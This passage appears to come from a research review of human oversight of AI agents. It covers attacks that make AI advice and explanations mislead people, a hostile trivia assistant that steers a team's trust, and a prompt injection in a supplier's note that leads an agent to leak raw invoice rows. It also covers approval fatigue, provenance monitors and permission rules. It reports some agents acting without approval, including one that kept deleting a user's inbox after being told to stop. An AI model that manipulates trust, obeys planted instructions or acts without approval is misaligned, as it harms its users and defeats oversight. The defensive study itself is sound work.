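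Suppose there are ten tasks, the AI normally errs 20 per cent of the time and the person 10 per cent, and an attack always fools the AI. According to their formulas, attacking the first two tasks produces an average of 1.9 errors, because the person stops using the AI after the first attack and the second has no effect. Attacking the last two produces 2.7. Attacking the first and last produces 3.3 if the person returns to the AI after three tasks alone. An attacker who waits therefore does more damage with the same number of attacks, and adding attacks can reduce the damage.

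The result depends on how quickly people forgive an AI, which Fan and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Their main simulation also made the person more accurate than the AI, so the person would have done better without advice. They report that only nine of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI since 2021 dealt meaningfully with human factors. Their search relied on keywords and similarity scores, so it may have missed some, but researchers have clearly neglected the subject.

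*Learning to Lie* describes a more active attacker. Three people answered trivia questions in a team with an AI assistant that they did not know was hostile. The assistant learned a model of how their trust changed and used it to steer the group towards worse decisions. It could harm the team with either of two versions of the model, one from earlier literature and one built from data.

### Explanations that mislead

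Designers often add explanations to help people judge an AI's advice, but attackers can manipulate the explanations too. Early work concerned programs that score people, for instance on their risk of committing another crime. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, change details of a case and measure how the score changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that many altered cases don't resemble real ones. Their biased program detected the altered cases and scored them without bias, so the explanations did not reveal its bias. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to stop this attack. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) made misleading explanations by hand, for example by hiding sensitive features, and showed in a study that these could lead domain experts to trust a program that did not deserve it.

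In 2024, Li and Yin automated a way to steer people's decisions by changing the AI's explanations. They collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks, such as judging whether someone earned over $50,000 or whether a text was toxic. They used these to train a small model that predicted people's decisions with 65 to 79 per cent accuracy. Software then adjusted the explanations, which showed how much each feature or word had contributed to the AI's recommendation, until the model predicted the decision the attacker wanted. The recommendations stayed the same, and the attacker needed no access to the AI.

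When new participants saw the altered explanations, their decisions were significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. Participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than the originals. Li and Yin conclude that people generally did not notice anything abnormal. This is plausible, but asking participants directly about tampering would have provided stronger evidence than similar ratings do.

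Language models make this easier because they can write a fluent argument for any answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Llama 3.3, an open model, wrote explanations for both right and wrong answers, varying the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based that trust on.

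About 65 per cent of the time, people said their trust rested mainly on the explanation. In those cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The abstract's statement that trust was "nearly identical" is too broad, because across all cases people trusted right answers about 0.4 points more.

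On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and business, but were much more sceptical of wrong answers in mathematics, history and law. People with bachelor's or master's degrees lowered their trust in wrong answers more than people with less education did. In HAT-Lab, however, people with advanced degrees noticed fewer attacks.

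The most persuasive explanations sounded like a competent expert, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy generally worked less well. The exact ranking is weak evidence, because the researchers compared 126 combinations and chance partly determined which ones came out at the top and bottom. The study also measured trust without asking people to act on the answers, and three-quarters of the answers were wrong, which is very different from ordinary use.

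Fan and colleagues found almost no carryover of trust from one question to the next, but they report that longer runs of detected attacks led to lower trust. However, they counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection, so the long runs would come disproportionately from people who gave low ratings throughout. The result therefore can't show how fast repeated attacks reduce trust.

### Reliance in coding and security work

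Some of the first evidence that people over-rely on language models in security came from programmers. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that it was secure. People who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities. The assistant used an early OpenAI model, so the error rates are weak evidence about current tools.

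*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) reported a less alarming result. Students with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10 per cent higher than students without one. But professional developers using GitHub Copilot showed the same misplaced confidence in the 2026 experiment. None of these assistants was under attack, so the studies show how much insecure code people accept before an attacker tries to add more.

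AI can also help people find attacks. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people use Llama 2 to look for phishing emails and 24 use GPT-4 to look for network intrusions. None were professional security analysts. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of attacks caught, and F1 combines the two.

| Task | Who decided | Precision | Recall | F1 |
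|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | AI alone | 60.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| Phishing | People alone | 72.7% | 91.2% | 80.9% |
| Phishing | Together | 76.6% | 94.2% | 84.5% |
| Intrusion | AI alone | 100.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Intrusion | People alone | 72.7% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| Intrusion | Together | 78.3% | 75.0% | 76.6% |

In both tasks, the teams had higher F1 scores than people or the AI alone, which is what appropriate reliance should achieve. But the study used only six emails and four network records, and the results for the AI alone match a single pass through them. The largest improvement, in intrusion recall, corresponds to catching 18 of 24 attacks instead of 24 of 41, and chance could easily produce that gap. Everyone in the intrusion task also worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

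Across both tasks, people corrected a wrong answer after good advice 28 times, kept a wrong answer despite good advice 14 times, and gave up a right answer for bad advice 8 times. Under-reliance therefore led to more wrong answers than over-reliance in this study, and a campaign that only urged people to distrust AI might have made the results worse.

In the phishing task, people followed advice more often when the AI sounded definite. Tariq and colleagues report a coefficient of 1.57, which multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 4.8. One participant said, "I think AI convinced me to change my mind (easily)". An attacker who controls an assistant's wording could make false advice sound certain and true warnings sound doubtful.

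### How much autonomy security experts would allow

The experts who would have to live with these errors want to keep the final say over the serious ones. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Autonomy*, interviewed 27 security professionals, mostly managers, about five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI does | Tasks that experts suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Prepares information | Summarise risks, draft policies |
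| Human approval | Proposes an action and waits | Isolate computers or install fixes in a major incident |
| Human veto | Acts unless a person stops it | Most actions that are far-reaching or hard to reverse |
| Execute and inform | Acts, then reports | Test for weaknesses, configure firewalls |
| Full automation | Acts without reporting each step | Monitor systems, assign and check user privileges |

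Experts weighed the AI's reliability against the harm an error could do, whether the error could be reversed, and how urgent the task was. One pointed out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment, sometimes breaks out within an hour of the initial infection. Waiting for a person may then be riskier than letting the AI disconnect a computer by mistake.

Another expert's rule was "never trust, and verify". This is sensible for a new tool, but checking everything gives up most of the speed that makes the AI useful. Roch and colleagues cite Lee and See's observation that people who are highly confident in themselves and have little trust in automation tend to fall back on manual control. Security experts fit that description well, and an attacker could push them further toward manual control by provoking a few embarrassing false alarms.

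The interviews record opinions more than practice. The experts tended to say they were familiar with AI, but using it for most of their daily tasks was still hypothetical, and the interviews took place before agents became common. The experts also overlooked deliberate attacks in some of their suggestions. They considered assigning user privileges a routine task suitable for full automation, but a compromised AI with that job could give an intruder access to everything.

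### Whether explanations and confidence displays help

An explanation improves reliance only if it helps people separate right advice from wrong advice. If it makes all advice more convincing, it raises *a* and *b* together, which helps while the AI is sound but does harm once an attacker has corrupted it. Li and Yin note that people in many earlier experiments struggled to use explanations well. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that the danger is greatest when the question is hard, the person knows little about it, and the explanation sounds authoritative.

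Explanations can work better if they argue against the user's current inclination to trust or distrust the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The software gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved accuracy by up to 20 per cent. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance. These are best-case figures, but the approach is promising because it targets both over-reliance and under-reliance. However, the software must estimate how much a person trusts the AI, and the attacker described by Lu and colleagues would want that information.

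Li and Yin also used their manipulation software benignly, to steer people towards a combination of human and AI judgement that was usually more accurate than either alone. People's decisions became more accurate in three of the four tasks. However, the altered explanations no longer described how the AI had reached its recommendation, so people made better decisions based on partly invented reasons. That may be tolerable in a guessing task, but a manager who has to justify a payment needs to know the real reasons for the recommendation.

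Confidence displays have a similar weakness. A score of 90 per cent is useful if the AI is right about 90 per cent of the time when it shows that score. Tariq and colleagues recommend calibrated displays but did not test one. An attack can break the calibration, because an AI that follows a planted instruction may still show its usual confidence. If the assistant writes the score itself, the attacker may be able to choose it. Even an admission of uncertainty, such as "only 65 per cent confident", can make a false explanation look honest.

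*Mitigating Human Errors and Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Synergy in Cybersecurity*, by Cau and Spano, called for experiments on attacks against explanation methods, and the defences are still mostly proposals. Fan and colleagues suggest having separate software check every citation and number in an explanation and label those it cannot verify. This would remove some of the false authority that made explanations persuasive, though a true citation can still support a wrong conclusion. Like evidence shown at the moment of approval, it would also give people something to check besides the quality of the writing. If the agent explains at length why a supplier's bank account has changed, the manager should still phone the supplier, using a number from an old contract because a compromised agent could supply a false one.

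## Asking the user to approve each action

Most deployed agents use approval prompts. But people approve many requests they should refuse, partly because the prompts come too often and partly because the prompts show too little information.

### What happens at an approval prompt

When the mail agent proposes to pay an invoice, its software checks whether the payment needs permission. If it does, the software pauses the agent and shows the manager some information about the payment. If the manager allows it, the software makes the payment. If the manager refuses, the software tells the agent, which may try something else.

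*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes how products vary this procedure. Some ask before every command, and others ask only before an action that crosses a sandbox boundary or matches a list of dangerous operations. Many offer an "always allow" button, which also permits later actions of the same kind. A few let the user edit the action before approving it.

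Approval prompts range from a bare "Allow this action?" to a full comparison of a file before and after the change. Most prompts for commands show only the command, which a programmer can often judge but an office manager usually can't.

Refusals can be ambiguous. A manager who rejects a payment may object to the account number or to the agent paying bills at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that approval prompts let users say which they mean, so that the agent does not propose a slightly different version of an action they never wanted.

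### Approval fatigue

People were used to clicking "accept" for years before AI agents began asking them to approve actions. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports that after new European privacy rules took effect in May 2018, more than 60 per cent of popular websites in Europe displayed cookie notices, and users quickly tired of them. In an earlier field experiment, *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010), 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent dialog. Even these users, who had sought out privacy, accepted the dialog more blindly the more it resembled a software licence agreement.

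Layout also affects consent. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, found that people accepted all cookies more than half of the time when nothing in the banner steered them. When the researchers put some options behind extra clicks, people shifted towards the options that were easier to reach. A click on "allow" may therefore reflect the layout of the buttons more than what the person wants.

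Browser warnings give a more hopeful picture. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded what people did after more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The table shows how often they continued to the website anyway:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Site's identity not verified (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

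Most people heeded the warnings about malicious software and phishing, which were almost always correct. But an SSL warning often means only that a site's owner has set something up badly. Chrome repeated its SSL warning on every visit, while Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site. Akhawe and Felt suspected that the repetition made Chrome's users pay less attention. But it would have raised Chrome's clickthrough rate even if they paid just as much attention, because someone who accepted one harmless site and visited it nine times was counted nine times.

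Wang and colleagues state that users click through more than 90 per cent of SSL warnings without reading them. However, they cite a study of professional security analysts for this, and both of Akhawe and Felt's figures are lower. People can heed warnings that are rare and usually right, but an agent's approval prompts are frequent and usually false alarms, because most concern actions the user wants.

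Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts, according to a much-quoted figure. Salerno and colleagues cite it as evidence of approval fatigue, but an approval rate alone can't establish that. If 93 per cent of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve exactly that many. The more important figure is how many harmful requests users approve.

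Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved them by default; some gave more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

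People probably overstate how carefully they read prompts. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 used "always allow" to make them go away. Software that treats each of these clicks as a lasting preference will keep widening the agent's permissions because the user was tired of prompts.

But practitioners check some requests more carefully than others. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent at requests they had not expected. One interviewee noticed that their agent, which was working in a confined environment, had asked to delete the computer's main drive. These habits help against conspicuous requests, but an attacker would prefer to use one that looks routine.

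### Whether people are indispensable

Wang and colleagues argue that agent security is mainly a problem of interaction between agents and people. They reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 deployed agent systems and 26 security add-ons, as of April 2026:

| Mechanism | Systems using it (of 21) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Configured boundaries, such as permitted folders | 16 | 4 |
| Approval while the agent runs | 15 | 5 |
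| Written policies | 14 | 13 |
| Labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted | 0 | 8 |
| A model that checks actions against the user's request | 0 | 5 |

Companies thus relied on approval prompts that few researchers had studied, while researchers developed data labels that no company had adopted.

Wang and colleagues give five reasons why people cannot be left out. Users' requests are imprecise, which makes them a poor standard for software to check actions against. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so a better model can't supply it. A model that guards another model may be misled by the same hidden instructions. A rule that the user states directly, such as "read only this folder", is more reliable than a model's prediction of what the user would want. Finally, 21 systems built by different organisations all kept people involved.

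The last reason is the weakest. Companies may use prompts because prompts are cheap to build, or because a user who clicked "allow" shares the blame. The agreement may also have been brief. According to Salerno and colleagues, a comparison of five commercial agents later in 2026 found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and letting a language model decide permissions.

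The point about missing information is much stronger. If only the manager knows that the firm is in a dispute with a supplier, the agent cannot infer from an ordinary invoice that it should wait, however intelligent it is. But this is a reason to ask the manager for the information, which the software could do with one question at the start, not a reason to make the manager approve 50 separate actions.

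Critics could accept all five reasons and still object that people approve actions too readily for their approval to be a safeguard. Wang and colleagues concede much of this, describing users as "OK-button machines" and concluding that no existing mechanism combines strong protection with little effort. They propose improving the prompts, citing SSL warnings, which people heeded more often after researchers redesigned them.

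eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reported that the redesign's graphics steered people towards the safe choice, but few of them understood the threat. A browser can steer people this way because leaving the site is nearly always safe. An agent's prompt has no such default, since a manager who refused everything would have to do the work by hand, so the manager has to understand the request to choose well.

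### What went wrong in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. It classes 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage. Agents had overwritten source code, erased home directories and leaked passwords. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the incidents and attacks involved irreversible losses.

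The researchers traced the causes to the model in 168 reports, to the agent's software in 218 and to user review in 105. Many reports had more than one cause. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt had not given enough information for a sound decision, so at least six reports involved both.

An approval prompt can give users little idea of what they are approving. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a long command that combined the edit with error handling and a check of the result. It also offered to stop asking about the editing tool, which would have permitted similar edits to any file. Short commands can be just as unclear. Approving a routine-looking request to run an installation script authorises whatever the script contains.

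Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This is plausible, but the reports are weak evidence that the prompts are the cause. Some of the 80 users may have turned prompts off because they wanted speed, and would have done so even if the prompts had been excellent. The reports also can't show how often prompts work, because someone who refuses a dangerous request has little reason to report it.

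### A permitted action that completes a forbidden task

Even a careful reader can approve a harmful action if the evidence against it is outside the approval request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in one supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

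Everything in the prompt looks right because the agent has permission to send files, the user approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. They distinguish it from a local violation, such as a message to a prohibited address, which a reader can see in the request itself.

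The proposed remedy is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval prompt that includes the relevant history. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states the consequence directly above the buttons. In the example, the user reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor, with links to the recorded events that support this. The user then decides whether the action breaks the restriction.

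A separate monitor supplies the evidence. It records what the agent's tools actually do, and never relies on the agent's own account. Let *L*(*z*) be the set of sources from which a file *z* descends. When the agent makes a new file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor applies the rule

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The new file inherits every source of every input, whether or not the agent used it. This keeps a sensitive source from disappearing from the record when the agent copies or renames something. But a file that contains only totals also comes from the raw rows, so its sources alone can't distinguish it from the forbidden file. The monitor also has to record the operations and check how the agent derived the file. It then returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

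### The ledger experiment

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one prompt for 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The plain prompt briefly described the action. The detailed prompt added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The log prompt added the user's original instructions and a list of all events in the order they happened. The ledger prompt contained the same facts as the log, but connected the relevant ones.

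| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Little of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from people refusing more requests of every kind. Compared with the plain prompt, people using the ledger approved 37 fewer unsafe requests but only seven fewer legitimate ones. The plain prompt's figures also show why the 93 per cent approval rate for Claude Code is so uninformative. If nearly all requests had been legitimate, volunteers using the plain prompt would have approved about 92 per cent overall while approving more than half of the unsafe ones.

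Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference or slightly increased unsafe approvals. With only 20 people per prompt, a few unusually careful participants could shift the result. Hossain and colleagues also don't say whether they assigned people to prompts at random, which matters for all four comparisons.

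The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they had the log or the ledger. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files, and these are the cases people are least likely to work out alone.

Better decisions took more time. Based on median times, 50 decisions take about 14 minutes with the plain prompt, 28 with the ledger and 32 with the log. These totals are approximate because medians don't reflect how long the slowest decisions took. The totals also exclude the time people need to return to what they were doing. Participants rated the ledger as much more demanding than the plain prompt (43.0 versus 27.3 on a standard workload scale).

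Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. In the experiment, half of the requests were unsafe. Suppose instead that one request in 1,000 is unsafe. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, using the ledger for all 1,000 would take almost five hours longer than using the plain prompt, and would cut the chance of approving the unsafe request from 55 to 24 per cent. People would also refuse about 142 legitimate requests instead of 83. In practice, they would probably relax after the first few hundred harmless requests, refusing fewer legitimate ones but approving more unsafe ones.

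The manager might accept an extra 17 seconds for a payment to a new account, but not for moving a meeting. The ledger therefore makes most sense as a prompt for a few serious actions.

### What the monitor could do alone

The experiment assumed that the monitor's statements were correct. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 violations. It caught 107, missed seven and marked six as unknown. The detection rate was 95 per cent for local violations and 86 per cent for cumulative ones. Of 120 legitimate actions, the monitor wrongly flagged five and marked two as unknown.

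They then let it block actions without asking anyone, including those it marked as unknown. They ran two small open models through 120 attacks and 120 legitimate tasks each:

| Model | Blocking | Attacks that caused an unsafe action | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 106 |

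This is a large reduction with a small downside, and it required no human attention. The tests used only 24 attack designs, each repeated several times, so the counts make the evidence look broader than it is. The monitor also had a complete record of the agent's actions, but many real tools would not report everything they do. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor caught only 64 per cent of cumulative violations, and blocking the unknowns reduced the completion of legitimate tasks to 77 per cent.

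Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor decide the clear cases and send the unknown ones to a person, with an explanation of what is missing. This seems the best use of the manager's limited attention. In the invoice example, the manager has already said what the auditor may receive, so there is little point in asking again unless the software can't determine whether report.csv breaks the rule. But if people see only the hard cases, they will need good evidence for each one, and nobody has tested how well they decide such cases.

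### Clearer records and false confidence

Improving the display can also make people more confident in wrong judgments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the record of an agent's work. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, and each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

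In the first study, participants used the existing display, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. When the agent asked for approval, four participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal.

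The second study compared three ways to summarise the record. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs, but people's explanations are consistent with it. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can make a plan look sensible while hiding a mistake in how the agent carried it out.

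For the third study, the researchers combined the list with links to the relevant actions and screenshots. Participants judged four finished tasks with the new display and four with the old one. Their accuracy barely changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct using the new display (77.1 per cent) and 35 of 48 using the old (72.9 per cent). When they found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. But when they missed one, they were more confident with the new display that the wrong answer was right, scoring 4.82 on a seven-point scale against 3.64 with the old.

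The researchers report these differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. It was 0.18 for accuracy, −0.65 for the time taken to find an error and 0.85 for confidence in a missed error. All three estimates are uncertain. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence starts at 0.01. The averages in the paper also imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. If so, the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors.

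One possible reason is that the new display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent recorded as met, even when that record was wrong. A manager checking a compromised mail agent this way would see check marks beside actions the attacker had caused.

The ledger avoids this by taking its evidence from a separate recorder. Confidence matched accuracy slightly better among people who used the ledger than among those who used the log. But every consequence statement in that experiment was true. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a false one could cause the over-reliance the ledger is meant to prevent, and they want to test whether people would notice. People probably would not notice often, since few noticed false output in HAT-Lab.

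### Before, during or after the action

The timing of a request for approval matters as much as its content. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person "in the loop" lacks meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the damage is done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervising an agent while it works, because people miss errors when they review only the output and developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance. Users may also prefer this, as Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

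Zhong and colleagues propose asking for approval after the agent acts, if its actions can be undone. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can work without interruption, and the user reviews the actual changes together at the end instead of guessing the effect of each command. YoloFS still asks before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a leak.

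On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. The second figure is high, given that each task was a single operation and the test software chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. In another test, 11 ordinary-looking commands secretly deleted or overwrote files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, leaving the user's final review as the only protection. No people took part in these tests, so they show that YoloFS reduces the number of prompts, but not that users would make the right decision in the final review.

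Only some of the mail agent's work can wait for a review like this. The agent can prepare 20 replies for the manager to read together before any go out, and it can move messages to a folder from which the manager can restore them. A review may come too late once the agent has sent a contract or paid an invoice, so the software has to ask first or apply a rule the manager has already set.

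## Permission rules set in advance and automatic review

Developers have two main ways to make an agent ask its manager for approval less often. They can write rules in advance, such as "never delete anything", or use automatic review, in which a second model judges each action the agent proposes. Both can greatly reduce the number of prompts, but in an experiment that compared them with requiring approval for every action, neither led people to block more overreach.

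### How a rule becomes a blocked action

Suppose the manager chooses "ask" for spending money and "never" for deleting. When the agent calls a tool, software checks which rules apply, then runs the action, shows an approval prompt or refuses. Ordinary code applies the rules, so the agent can't get an exception by arguing.

An instruction typed into the chat does not constrain an agent the way a preset permission rule does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when told to.

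Rules can fail when the software matches them to tools. The manager thinks in terms of spending and deleting, but tools have technical names, and nobody checks that their descriptions are accurate. Yan built a program that uses a language model to assign tools to categories based on their descriptions, and tested it on 120 tools that people had labelled. Under a simulated "never" rule, the program failed to block 14 per cent of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user changed these figures to 11 and 7 per cent. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate might be lower in an ordinary office. But all the descriptions were honest, and a hostile supplier could write a misleading one, as Invariant Labs did for its adding tool.

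A rule can permit much more than its author realised. Programmers often let an agent run any command that begins with "python", which allows it to run any program written in the Python language, including one that deletes files or sends them anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules were about as broad as the Python one. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same habit among staff at OpenAI. One person's settings always allowed a command that started another copy of the agent with its protections off. The manager could make a similar mistake by allowing all replies to existing contacts, if these included a competitor that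 had once written to the firm.

### What the settings promise

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 research proposals for letting users influence an agent's permissions. The designs range from rules that users write almost like computer programs to systems in which a model guesses the policy from the user's request. Enforcement also ranges from ordinary code to another model's judgement.

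The proposals' three main aims are to require little work from the user, define rules precisely, and enforce them with ordinary code. Each aim appears in 11 or 12 proposals, but no proposal fully achieves all three. The aims are hard to combine because rules are easiest to state in everyday language, which a model then has to interpret. Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

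Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that some settings did not do what their labels suggested. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool. With "Needs approval" selected, it once created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request, though a model's account of its own software is weaker evidence than the log. Users could not turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, but a manager who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked.

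Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works on the user's files, did not let users withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but reopening an old session restored it. ChatGPT required approval to use Gmail in ordinary chat, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without approval. Codex was clearer because it had a labelled setting for automatic review. The setting was off by default, but turning it on applied automatic review to every tool in the session.

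These were walkthroughs of closed products that change often, so the details may be out of date. They still show that the number of settings in a product is a poor measure of how much control its users have.

### An experiment with three permission systems

Yan tested whether rules protect people better than prompts do. The 113 participants, US residents who did not work in the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, including 11 that the day's tasks required and seven that overreached, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

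One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automatic review, in which a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

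| Permission system | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Automatic review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| User's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan estimates that rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but once the time spent writing the rules is included, the time saved could be due to chance. The time saved would probably grow over many days, since people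 write their rules only once.

The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. When prompted, they blocked 66 of 199 overreach actions and approved the other 133. These approvals accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under rules, and the remaining 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule. The few rules that made the decision in advance worked better, blocking 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered.

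People with rules approved 66.8 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent for people who approved every action. The first figure is slightly inflated because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, which removed some of the most cautious decisions. But the gap remains when every action is counted, with 60.4 per cent of all overreach going ahead under rules. It is unknown why people who had just written rules were more permissive, though writing them may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

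The experiment is weaker evidence about automatic review. Its model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants for a final decision, so the result doesn't show how well a model would block overreach alone. The result suggests that removing eight prompts about harmless actions did not make people much better at judging the others.

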